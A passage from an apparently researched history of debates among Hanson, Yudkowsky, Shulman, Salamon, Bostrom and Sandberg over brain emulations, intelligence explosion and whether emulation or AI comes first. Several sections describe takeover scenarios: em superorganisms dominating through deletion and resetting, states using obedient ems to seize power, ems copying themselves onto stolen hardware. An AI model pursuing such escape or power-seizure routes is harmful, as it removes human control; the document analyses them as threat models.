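
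Hanson also doubted that a better design for a mind would matter so much. He compared a mind to New York, which has badly placed roads and subways but would still beat a well-planned new city in the desert, because the people and businesses are already there. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know too little, and had gone on to build Cyc, a huge collection of knowledge entered by hand. Hanson argued that if content matters most, developers who share it will outgrow any who work alone, and commercial pressure will push them towards common standards, as it did with cars. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc did not work even as well as Eurisko had.

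Hanson looked at earlier great transitions for evidence on who gains from them. The first humans gained far more than their closest relatives. When farming spread, the invading farmers contributed about 20% to 50% of the later population in the places he cited, and the rest came from locals who had copied them. He estimated that Western Europe, which started the industrial revolution, increased its share of the world's descendants by a factor of less than 2.5. He thought the leaders' advantage shrank from one transition to the next mainly because other people's ideas became easier to copy.

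This series is short, and it measures gains in descendants. Hanson acknowledged that Europe gained more in wealth, and for a time more still in political control, which is closer to what Yudkowsky worried about. Yudkowsky objected more generally that economic models of growth treat the researcher's brain as a black box that never gets bigger or faster. Hanson did not object to looking inside the box, but he wanted people to do it with concepts that had already proved useful on other problems, and he thought Yudkowsky's had not.

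Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the claim that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, so the main change was that twenty more people were undecided. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

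Afterwards Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten were missing, each comparable to Judea Pearl's work on causality. He thought the small anatomical difference between chimpanzees and humans showed how much a few changes to a brain can achieve. Hanson attributed human dominance to culture, which brings few benefits until a species can pass on enough of it. Language, he argued, made culture far more precise. Both explanations fit the evidence the two men discussed, and neither man proposed a test that could show which explanation was right.

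### What emulation changes in the quarrel

Early in the 2008 exchange, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial design choices, and small if information leaks or competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others. Judged by these factors, hand-built AI could be dangerous if it depends on a few deep insights that one team might find and keep secret. Emulation needs no new theory of mind, so many firms could work on it at once.

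In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how he expected the race to go. As long as an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs a trillion dollars, nobody will pay for it. Once the cost falls below a billion, dozens of groups will try. Most will run out of money within a decade, and the others will learn from their failures. Eventually one group will produce an em that is clearly sane and cooperative but far too expensive to sell, and the news will attract enormous investment. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he did not expect the leader to be much more than a year ahead.

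The leader would then have to make its em cheaper. Hanson expected it to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, through many small shortcuts, before further savings became hard to find. Sales would begin once an em cost less than the wages of some profession. Another team might reach that point first, and yet another might be the first to get costs very low. Winning over regulators and customers would also take months or years. The winners would become extremely rich, and their country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but Hanson saw no way for the winners to take over the world.

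Yudkowsky challenged the idea that efficiency gains would be easy. He argued that anyone who could make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would understand minds well enough to improve them or to write an AI from scratch. Hanson answered that he was measuring efficiency relative to a first emulation, which would probably copy far more detail than it needed. This accounts for the early gains, because a team can leave out detail and check whether the em still behaves normally. It leaves open how much more efficient ems could get before the team needed the understanding Yudkowsky described.

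### Could the first team with ems leap ahead?

A year's lead may be long in this setting, because fast ems would experience it as centuries, and among the first jobs they could take is research on better ems. Shulman made this argument in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", a guest post published the same day as Hanson's. Let s be the stock of knowledge about em design, measured in researcher-years, h the project's hardware, and e the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

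ds/dt = h · e(s)

More knowledge makes ems more efficient, so the same hardware runs more researchers, who add to the knowledge faster.

The outcome depends on the shape of e(s). Suppose that doubling knowledge doubles efficiency, and that a project with its own computers doubles both once a year. If a government gives it ten times the hardware, the doubling time falls to about five weeks. If the project instead has to quadruple its knowledge to double its efficiency, efficiency rises in a straight line, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. More hardware makes the line steeper but does not produce an explosion. Hanson's view that savings soon become hard to find is closer to the second case. Shulman replied that only thousands of human researchers would still be making good progress when ems became affordable, so millions of em researchers should get much further even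 with diminishing returns. Neither had measurements of e(s), since nobody had built an em.

Hanson called the argument a basic economic confusion. He said that a firm that makes ems cheaply earns profits, but anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky thought the leader would still have an advantage because it gets its em researchers wholesale while others pay retail. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. If the firm could rent an em out for $100 an hour, using that em in its own laboratory would cost it $100 an hour, whatever the em cost to make. Miller added that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed.

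Hanson's point holds once ems are on the market and rivals can hire them at the same price. But Shulman was describing a leader that keeps its ems to itself, so rivals cannot hire em researchers at any price. Hanson expected the leader to sell anyway because the revenue would be huge. Shulman thought a firm would make more by improving its product before selling it, because rivals would copy the design as soon as it went on sale.

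He also doubted that governments would leave such a firm alone. Ems would make most human workers uncompetitive and upset the military balance, so a president who understood this would nationalize the project. A state could then scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies and disarm everyone else. Miller similarly expected a race between the American and Chinese militaries in which both took risks they would rather avoid. Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He thought that people adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology, and that fear of total war can cause it. He had assumed that early projects would mainly seek profit, but he conceded that one could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run one.

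The order in which the technologies mature also matters. Yudkowsky pointed out that if very fast computers arrive before good scans, the first useful em might run at a thousand times human speed. A one-day lead would then equal nearly three years of research at human speed. If computers mature last, the first ems might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. Hanson's picture of firms slowly cutting the cost of an overpriced em fits the second case.

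Shulman's next post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", considered the ordinary em economy. It imagines that Google employs millions of copies of Alice, a programmer, who earn just enough to rent their hardware. Copies of Bob, who has learned a new programming language, then begin doing the same work for less. Google is about to evict the Alices, which would end their lives. They are numerous and capable, they trust each other, and other ems expect the same treatment soon. If they resist, the owners of capital may lose everything. If ems can be made obedient enough to accept eviction, a government or firm could also use obedient ems to seize power. Shulman thought Hanson's em economy could not be stable without also making a takeover possible.

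### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman developed this into a paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He thought that emulation would probably not come first, but asked what would happen if it did. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and argued that competition would strongly favour such groups.

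Their advantage comes from being able to delete members freely. Suppose the group saves the state of an em translator when she is rested and has just read a client's files. Whenever a short job comes in, the group can start a fresh copy from that state, have it do the translation, and then delete it. Shulman thought this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group could also train a million copies by different methods, delete all but the best, and repeat the process starting from those. Ems who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape rather than be deleted.

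Deletion also keeps the members loyal. The group can test copies of one em in staged situations and inspect her software until it is confident of her motives. A copy's values may drift with experience, so each works only for a limited time before the group deletes her and starts a new copy from the trusted saved version. Such a group can keep an agreement without a court. For example, it can develop a better-trained em and refrain from flooding the market with copies, whereas an ordinary firm would need patents and police to stop piracy.

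Shulman did not think such people would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. Hanson had suggested in a 1994 article that ems' attitudes to death might change in this way.

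In Shulman's account, power then concentrates in stages. In a market where wages are close to subsistence, even a modest productivity advantage lets superorganisms outbid other ems for hardware, so they come to make up most of the em population. A country that bans them grows more slowly than one that doesn't, and if economies double within weeks, it soon falls far behind. War also favors superorganisms. Suppose each of two powers can destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new hardware, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

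The last stage can be peaceful. Rival superorganisms might sign a treaty to limit dangerous technology and enforce it with joint inspection teams of copies from every party. The inspectors could go anywhere, and their partners would regularly reset them to saved states so that they could not carry secrets home. On a large enough scale, this produces what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that no rival can challenge. Shulman thought a singleton might permanently impose terrible values. He also thought it might prevent competition from pushing ems to adopt any change that raised output, even at the risk of insanity, until nothing that humans value was left.

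### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He separated a general argument, that evolution favours ever larger groups with shared values, from a more concrete argument about ems.

Against the general argument, he observed that successful species and organizations share values closely only on small scales. A firm has more unity of purpose than a nation, and a single brain has more than a family. As parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart, and checking for this and correcting it could take a lot of resources. Even if ems made it easier, he argued, the best size for a group would become somewhat larger, not worldwide. This is a good answer to the claim that shared values alone lead to a single world power. It is less effective against Shulman's method, since no existing firm or species can restore its members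 to an earlier state.

Hanson also doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a mind and kept in a small file that every copy shares. But resetting an em restores her whole mind, so nobody has to find her values. Resetting also erases whatever she has learned since, and Hanson's argument was stronger on this point. If copies keep adapting to different jobs, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. If they all go back to one central version, that version may be good at the average job but worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism therefore has to give up either some innovation or some unity. Shulman's group could save a new trusted state after each round of training, but it would then have to test every specialist's loyalty separately, and the number of versions that might drift apart would grow.

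He was more speculative about loyalty. He wrote that evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so pushing minds further in that direction would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. That might be true of redesigned minds, but Shulman's plan relies mostly on choosing unusual people who already have the right attitudes, and it would need only a few of the billions of candidates.

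Hanson proposed contracts to achieve the productivity gains. Before copying, an em can agree that each copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. He compared this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, and most of whom still respected property. Ems would have to be selected to some extent for accepting such terms peacefully, but less than they would for devotion to a group. They need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little extra.

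This answers much of Shulman's argument about productivity. A translator who has agreed to stop after an hour is as useful as one who stops out of devotion, provided she does stop. Shulman's 2008 post about the Alices gives a reason to doubt that they would stop when millions of them face eviction together. Contracts also do less to prevent piracy. Shulman argued that the rewards for illegal copying would be unprecedented and that the courts might not keep up.

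They help least between states, which have no court above them. Hanson granted that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but replied that people can act together without sharing values and can coordinate badly even when they share values perfectly. He did not explain why the threat of retaliation would deter a power that could replace its dead, or discuss the joint inspectors.

In a note added the same day, he conceded that copies of the same trained em would find it a little easier to agree on values. Because training an em intensively is expensive, he thought such copies would probably do all the work in some range of tasks. He saw no particular reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales.

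## 2009 to 2014: Why MIRI and FHI writers expected AI before emulation

Most of Shulman's colleagues at MIRI and FHI shared his doubt that brain emulations would be the first human-level machines. In the years around his 2010 paper on superorganisms, they explained why and debated whether anyone should try to speed up emulation anyway.

### Useful parts before a faithful whole

Nobody will hire an em of a contract lawyer, for example, unless it thinks much as she does, so the scan and the cell models both have to be accurate almost throughout. The builders of a neuromorphic AI could instead take a single principle from the brain and write ordinary software for the rest.

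People working towards an em would probably discover such principles along the way. To test a cell model, they would have to check whether simulated circuits behave like real ones. They would also need wiring diagrams of whole brain regions and computers large enough to simulate them. All of this would help people build a brain-like AI, and scientists usually publish such results as they get them. AI developers could therefore use the early results while neuroscientists were still working on the rest.

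Let s be the date when neuroscientists know enough of the brain's principles to be useful, d the further time engineers need to turn those principles into a human-level AI, and e the date of the first working em. Neuromorphic AI beats emulation if

s + d < e

The writers at MIRI and FHI expected knowledge of how brain regions work to arrive well before brain emulation, because it requires only part of what an emulation requires. Emulation could still come before AI, since turning that knowledge into AI might take a long time. Someone who knows how a brain region works may still have no idea how to build a mind with it.

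In a 2014 article on PsyPost, Bostrom accepted Hanson's point that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough, but he expected AI to come first. He thought the technology would produce a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind" before it could preserve a person's beliefs and personality, and that even before then the work "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supported this by pointing out that AI researchers had often borrowed from the study of living things. Artificial neurons came from work on the anatomy of the nervous system, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) came from behaviourist psychology, and genetic algorithms came from the theory of evolution. He also listed questions of interest to AI developers that brain research might answer, such as how the brain stores structured information in memory,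 how it represents concepts, and whether the cortex has a standard processing unit. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a survey chapter for an academic collection, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise expected insights to keep passing from neuroscience to AI. They thought emulation might be largely an engineering problem, which would make its date easier to predict than that of other kinds of AI.

Better hardware also helps AI developers, including those who ignore the brain. A computer that can run an em can also run many experiments on AI designs that would otherwise be impractical. If hand-built AI needs less computing power than an em, the hardware for it will be ready sooner.

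Some people argued that AI would come first by comparing it with aircraft. Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned birds and planes in their 2011 poll only to explain what they meant by a completely artificial design, but people discussing MIRI's work online used the comparison as an argument. Engineers built planes once they had a theory of lift, without first making an artificial bird. Critics replied that, unlike flight, intelligence may not depend on a few simple principles. If intelligence is complicated at every level, copying a brain could be the easiest way to get it. The comparison shows how a designed machine can come first, but it gives no reason to think that intelligence is like flight in this respect.

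### The brain as tangled code

Hanson's comparison of the brain with old software suggests an answer to the argument about neuromorphic AI. Programmers call a program "spaghetti code" when its parts depend on each other in so many undocumented ways that nobody can safely take one out and use it elsewhere. Hanson has applied the term to what humans inherited from evolution. Evolution keeps whatever works, even when different functions are mixed together and hard to understand.

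If the brain is like this, neuroscientists could have a good model of every type of cell and a complete wiring diagram and still not know which features matter. Similarly, a company that emulates its old computer learns very little about the program running on it. The data would then be of little use to AI developers until there was enough of it to run the whole brain. In terms of the inequality, s would come late or d would be very long.

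A comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* uses an analogy to explain why emulation could bring a sudden jump in technology. An advanced civilization keeps its nanotechnology in a locked building near us. Our lock-picking tools might improve steadily for years without giving us any nanotechnology, and then one day we would have all of it. Emulation could be similar because it means copying an existing technology rather than designing one. This fits Hanson's view well, but the MIRI writers would say that researchers could learn quite a lot about how the brain works before they could emulate it.

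Salamon agreed with Hanson that the brain is a tangle. In a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon pointed to a human head and said it "looks a whole lot like spaghetti code". But Salamon took this to mean that ems would be hard to improve piece by piece, and still expected brain research to speed up brain-like AI.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate what a brain has learned from how it learns. An adult lawyer's knowledge of contracts is spread over a vast number of connections, and there is little reason to think anyone could read it off a scan. The rules for changing those connections may be much simpler. Different areas of the cortex look broadly alike although they do different jobs, which suggests that they share some of the same rules. A neuromorphic AI needs the rules and perhaps a rough layout, and it can get the knowledge from training. Hanson's answer is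 therefore convincing about a brain's knowledge but much less so about its learning rules, which AI developers would most like to copy.

A reader of the 2011 workshop's report gave another reason to doubt the neuromorphic argument. Developers with good models of neurons, the reader wrote, should be about as far from neuromorphic AI as developers with transistors are from ordinary AI. Someone replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already evolved to be good parts for an intelligent system, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that developers could simulate its simpler parts first. The example only helps people who can understand it, though, so the argument still depends on how hard Hanson's tangle is to understand.

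The historical record up to 2014 was mixed. Artificial neurons and reinforcement learning show that very coarse ideas about brains or behaviour can help AI a lot, even without a map of the brain's connections. But both ideas were decades old by then, so they are weak evidence of how much more AI developers would gain from detailed brain data.

Even if Hanson were entirely right about the tangle, hand-built AI that borrows almost nothing from biology could still come first.

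Experts disagreed sharply about emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, who asked several groups to choose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The question was about contributions, not which would come first, so someone who expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI could also have chosen it. Still, the absence of votes from the most cited group suggests that leading AI researchers did not think progress in their field depended on brain scanning.

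A commenter in one of the online discussions suggested that emulation might still come first if the last stretch of the work went quickly. Suppose a laboratory emulates the brain of a small mammal, weighing about a gram, at a thousandth of its natural speed. A human brain weighs over a thousand times as much, so emulating one in real time would take roughly a million times the computing power. If only better hardware could close that gap, it would take 20 doublings, or two to three decades, and AI developers would have plenty of time to use what neuroscientists had learned. But if programmers could make the emulation far more efficient, an impressed military might pay for a human brain emulation within a few years.

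### Why they hoped to be wrong

Hardly any of these writers were pleased with their forecast. One participant in the workshop connected with the 2009 Singularity Summit later recalled that almost everyone there, including Yudkowsky and Hanson, hoped uploads would come first. The exceptions were people building general AI without working on its safety. According to another account of the post-Summit workshops, everyone hoped for uploads first. These were small gatherings of people who already worried about AI, so their agreement reflects the community's outlook more than the strength of the case for preferring uploads.

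The MIRI and FHI writers would have welcomed accurate brain emulations, but they could not see how to get them without first getting neuromorphic AI, which would not have a human upbringing and could not be relied on to have human feelings.

Salamon explained the reasons for the wish in a talk at a 2011 research conference, one of two talks that MIRI (2014) later released. Salamon thought a world of ems would be unstable, as the present world was. In Salamon's view, present conditions would sooner or later give way to a lasting totalitarian state, human extinction, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a controlled one. Salamon asked whether a period of emulation would make the good outcome, a controlled explosion, more likely.

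In the abstract for the talk, Salamon gave three ways in which it might:

- People already know a good deal about human psychology. They could decide in advance whom to scan, and design institutions in which ems would have reasons to behave well.
- Ems can run fast and in many copies, so they could keep a closer watch on later AIs that are less like humans.
- Fast ems would have a lot of time to think for each unit of computing power, which would favour AI designs based on theory over designs found by brute force.

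The third is the least obvious. If a team tries out AI designs more or less at random, and each trial takes a large computer a week, that week lasts about 19 years for an em running at a thousand times human speed. It would make sense for the em to spend those years working out why a design should succeed. Salamon connected this with Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months as computers improve. The joke would not hold for ems, because faster computers also make ems faster, so computers never improve from an em's point of view.

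The usefulness of the 4,000 subjective years in Salamon's arms-race example depends on what the safety work involves. Emulated researchers would think a thousand times faster, but an experiment that needs a week on a computer would still take a week. The leader would also have to wait four calendar years despite the great wealth and power available, and no rival could be close to hand-built AI during that time.

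Salamon also mentioned several dangers. A dictator could keep resetting ems to a saved state so that their goals never changed. A clan could take over through economic means or hacking. People who tried to make ems smarter by editing their brains could quickly make them inhuman, and long competition could erode the values that had made ems attractive.

Two readers of the workshop report later argued about who would benefit from the extra time. One pointed out that ems would give people building dangerous AI just as many subjective years as people building safe AI, so the safety researchers would gain only if they controlled most of the ems, which seemed unlikely. The other thought this would still be a fairer race than the present one. Safe AI is much harder to build than AI in general, so today its developers would need a very large advantage in people and computers, whereas a group that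 came to dominate emulation by a narrow margin could take all the time it wanted. The second reader added that such a group would gain little by hurrying, since it would already have most of what a powerful AI could give it, but the first replied that people might be stupid enough to hurry anyway.

### What the 2011 workshop concluded

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Summit and published a short report in 2012. The workshop included an attempt at expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from a group. Participants estimated the chance of a "win" for humanity depending on which technology came first. They put it at roughly 14% if hand-built AI came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be friendly.

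The arguments for and against speeding up emulation must have seemed fairly evenly matched, since the participants needed a tiebreaker. They thought timing was the most important one, and they decided against speeding up emulation because they worried that superintelligent machines would come sooner.

The report acknowledges "many shortcomings" in the design of the elicitation and limits its conclusion to the considerations the group had looked at so far. Readers were also unsure whether a win in this estimate included partial successes, such as a future in which an AI fills the universe with pleasure and little else. One reader was much less optimistic than the participants seemed to be.

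The group didn't want to hasten emulation, even though a 14% chance of success with hand-built AI is a low bar for it to beat. The reason is that funding emulation research might mostly make neuromorphic AI arrive before hand-built AI, and only rarely make ems arrive first. In that case, the low chance of success with hand-built AI is a weak argument for the funding.

The tiebreaker also makes sense only if ems were unlikely to arrive first. Speeding up the research might leave five fewer calendar years to prepare. That loss would be trivial if the research really led to Salamon's 4,000 subjective years, but serious if it led to neuromorphic AI instead.

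The group's advice covered emulation research as a whole. Readers noticed that it did not rule out supporting the parts of that research that help neuromorphic AI least, and a member of the institute confirmed this. Better machines for slicing and scanning brains might be an example, since they produce data without explaining it. Nobody in the exchange had worked out which topics would qualify.

Muehlhauser and Salamon described the institute's wider policy in their 2012 chapter. They wanted research that reduces risk to advance faster than research that increases it, so that people would know how to make a superhuman AI safe before anyone knew how to build one. Emulation research was hard to classify this way because the same experiments could reduce risk or increase it.

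### Bostrom's two transitions

In the fourteenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called two technologies coupled if developing one tends strongly to lead to the other, either because the second needs the first or because it is an obvious next step. Hastening a technology you want is no use if you can only get it by first developing one you don't want. He thought it was debatable how closely emulation and neuromorphic AI are coupled, but he saw a good chance that emulation research would produce neuromorphic AI first.

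He considered neuromorphic AI a bad outcome, and probably worse than AI designed from scratch. Engineers usually have to understand fairly well how a mind will work to design it from scratch, but they could assemble a neuromorphic AI from copied parts without that understanding. The makers of an em also copy what they do not understand, but they copy a whole person, with human motives, whereas a neuromorphic AI could have goals that are not human at all.

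Bostrom then examined the claim that ems themselves would be safer, and was less convinced by it than Salamon had been. He wrote that we know what human minds can and can't do, but not how they would respond to changes meant to make them cleverer, whereas a careful programmer might design an AI to be predictable even as it improved. An em might inherit the motives of the person it was copied from only if the copy was very accurate, and humans can be selfish and cruel. Even someone of excellent character might behave differently after becoming vastly more capable and getting a chance to rule the world. Bostrom was also unsure that emulation would lead to a slower takeoff. If it did, a world with many competing powers would be more likely, and he doubted that such a world would be good.

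His most original objection was that if ems came first, humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions, because ems would not make AI obsolete and it would still follow. There might be only one transition if AI came first, since mature AI would make ems obsolete for nearly every purpose.

Let r be the chance of catastrophe if humans go straight to AI. On the other path, let r₁ be the chance of catastrophe when ems arrive, and r₂ the chance when AI arrives in a world that already has ems. The chances of getting through are

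AI first: 1 − r

ems first: (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Emulation first is therefore safer only if

r₂ < 1 − (1 − r)/(1 − r₁)

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the risk is 40% if humans go straight to AI, and that the arrival of ems carries its own risk of 15%. The formula gives 1 − 0.60/0.85, or about 29%. Ems would therefore have to reduce the risk from AI from 40% to about 29% to offset the risk of their own arrival.

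| What comes first | Calculation | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built AI | 1 − 0.40 | 60% |
| Ems, who cut the risk from AI to 20% | 0.85 × 0.80 | 68% |
| Ems, who cut the risk from AI to 35% | 0.85 × 0.65 | 55% |
| Neuromorphic AI, with a risk of 55% | 1 − 0.55 | 45% |

Someone who is more confident that AI will go well gets a different answer. If going straight to AI carries a risk of only 10%, then adding a 15% risk from ems makes things worse, even if ems remove the danger from AI completely.

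Bostrom did expect ems to reduce the second risk, because the gap between ems and an AI would be smaller than the gap between humans and an AI. Emulation would also extend the lead of whoever developed it first, much as in Salamon's example. A team six months ahead, with patient and cooperative ems running 100,000 times faster than people, would have 50,000 subjective years to work on controlling AI before a rival had ems. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives Bostrom's overall view that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the transition to AI, but that it is unclear whether this outweighs the danger of having two transitions.

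With the invented numbers, coupling can also determine whether a push for emulation is worthwhile. In the hopeful case, the chance of getting through is 68% if ems come first, but it falls to 45% if the push produces neuromorphic AI instead. If q is the probability of that happening, the overall chance is (68 − 23q)%, which equals the 60% for hand-built AI when q is about 35%. Anyone who thinks neuromorphic AI is more likely than that should oppose the push, even if they believe ems are the best way to begin. Most people at MIRI and FHI seem to have been in roughly this position.

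The arithmetic counts every future without a catastrophe as equally good, although a crowded em economy that slowly lost everything people value would not be a success. It also treats a push for emulation as always changing which technology comes first. The push might not change the order, and then it would do neither good nor harm, apart from its cost and any effect on timing.

Bostrom was also cautious because of timing. He thought somebody might have an unexpected insight and write an AI soon, but he was confident that emulation was at least fifteen years away because it requires so many laborious steps. Money spent on emulation would therefore make a difference mainly if AI was slow to arrive.

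According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who is pessimistic about humans learning to control AI, and relatively unworried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of many competing powers. That person would also expect emulation and AI at about the same time by default, since otherwise a push is unlikely to change which comes first, and would want superintelligence neither very early nor very late. The preferred timing depends partly on how much weight they give to people alive today, many of whom will die in the coming decades unless advanced technology saves them. Few people would meet all these conditions, and Bostrom did not recommend the policy. In the PsyPost article he suggested that the most attractive path might be for humans to improve their own biological intelligence first.

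### Sandberg's more favourable view

Sandberg was more favourable to emulation than most of his colleagues. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), he and Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. Computers would be slower, so the first ems would be few and slow, and society would have longer to adjust. They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them.

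This is almost the reverse of the workshop's advice, but the two address different questions. Eckersley and Sandberg compared early ems with late ones, while the workshop participants worried mostly about what else the research would produce. If that research is likely to produce neuromorphic AI before ems, humanity may never benefit from a gentle arrival of ems.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the safety of ems would depend heavily on computer security. Ems would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers, but if computing time were easy to steal, a few ems could copy themselves onto other people's machines and upset the balance of power. They tentatively favoured open research, on the assumption that good security is possible.

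Sandberg addressed the neuromorphic worry more directly in 2019, at a workshop run by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research. The foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, opened the day by warning that such research might reveal the crucial insights that make superintelligent AI possible. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Koene and Sandberg discussed this and concluded that emulation research would not necessarily reveal those insights, and that its findings might not help AI research very much.

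Wiley, a member of the foundation's board, suggested that neuroscience might well uncover the brain's algorithms and so speed up AI, but that people who want to emulate a brain can concentrate on how individual neurons work. This is close to Hanson's answer and has the same weakness. A project aimed only at emulation could perhaps avoid studying how circuits compute, but it would still have to test its circuits, and AI developers could study the scans. Wiley summarized the effect on AI research as unclear.

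Others at the workshop were less encouraging. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, worried about highly capable emulations that are not quite human. He thought that if an em gained an advantage by giving up part of its humanity, emulation might set off its own runaway process. Ben Goertzel, who leads an open project to build general AI, thought emulation was a terrible way to make a self-improving machine and expected engineered AI to do better.

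When Foresight Institute announced the 2023 workshop that Sandberg co-hosted near Oxford, it recalled the old concern that spillover from the neuroscience might advance AI without making it safer, and noted that no consensus had developed. The earlier discussions had mostly assumed that emulation was a long way off and that the date of human-level AI was very uncertain. Once many people came to expect AI soon, the 2011 tiebreaker became much weaker, because emulation research could hardly speed up AI by much if it was about to arrive anyway. The same change made it less likely that ems could arrive in time.

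## 2012 to 2020: Hanson's estimate that hand-built AI was centuries away

Emulation can come first only if ordinary AI research is slow. In 1994 Hanson mostly assumed it was, based on his nine years in the field. In August 2012, shortly after returning to a conference on the kind of AI he used to work on, he gave a numerical estimate of its pace.

Specialists in probability had set up the conference, Uncertainty in AI, because other AI researchers had little interest in mathematics. When Hanson presented a paper on probability at the main AI conference in 1991, someone asked how it could be AI "since it uses math". By 2012 such methods were standard. The most impressive demonstration he saw was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences as true of the video and about 8% as describing something important in it. Hanson considered this good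 work on a very hard problem.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years his area had come 5–10% of the way from its starting point to human-level ability, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. A few others at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At that rate, he wrote, AI probably had at least a century to go, and "maybe a great many centuries".

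### From a percentage to a date

If researchers cover a share p of the distance in T years and continue at the same speed, the whole journey takes T/p years, and the time left is

R = T/p − T

With T = 20, an answer of 10% gives a total of 200 years, with 180 remaining. An answer of 5% gives 400 years, with 380 remaining, which from 2012 means the year 2392. When p is small, small differences in it change the result greatly. An answer of 2% instead of 5% adds 600 years.

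Hanson relied heavily on this calculation. When a journalist asked him why ems, rather than advanced algorithms, would do the work of the future, he cited the same 5–10% and a range of two to four centuries, according to io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. He added that minds depend on "a vast storehouse of tricks" inherited from evolution, most of them unconscious, so people underestimate how much their minds do when a task feels easy.

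### Hanson's informal survey

Between 2012 and 2017 Hanson put the same question to researchers he met at talks and workshops, and added their answers to his post. The forecasting research group AI Impacts lists the answers by subfield in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page it kept updating. Melanie Mitchell put progress at 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan put it at 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, and Henry Kautz later gave 10% for the same field. Wendy Hall (computer-assisted training) and Aaron Dollar (robotic grasping) both gave less than 1%, and Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations that humans can understand. Two people said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding a solution that meets a set of conditions) had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

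In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), an analysis written mainly by Asya Bergal, AI Impacts extrapolated the answers to a median of 372 years from 2020. A 5% answer from 2012 yields exactly that figure, since 5% in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

The estimates behind the median vary enormously. Cardie's 20% implies human-level language processing in about 73 years from 2020, while Husfeldt's figure implies nearly 4,000 years for explanation. The median is also sensitive to changes in a single answer. If we count constraint satisfaction as already finished and treat the conference group as one answer in the middle of its range, there are fifteen answers, with seven on each side of the median of 372 years. If Mitchell had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have dropped to about 240 years.

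Nine of these people also said whether progress had been speeding up. Four said it had, three thought it was steady, and two thought it was slowing down. All three answers from 2012 were "steady". From 2015 on, three of the four who answered reported acceleration, and all three placed it within the previous five years. Hanson's own experience of steady progress may therefore have been accurate in 2012 but out of date by the time he published the book.

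### Why Hanson trusted this question more than a direct one

Most AI researchers give much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

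Hanson discussed the conflict in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He accepted that people say 40 or 50 years, but thought their answers were too inconsistent to believe. Grace and colleagues had asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, and the combined answer was 122 years. If machines can do all tasks more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all jobs, so the two dates should be close together.

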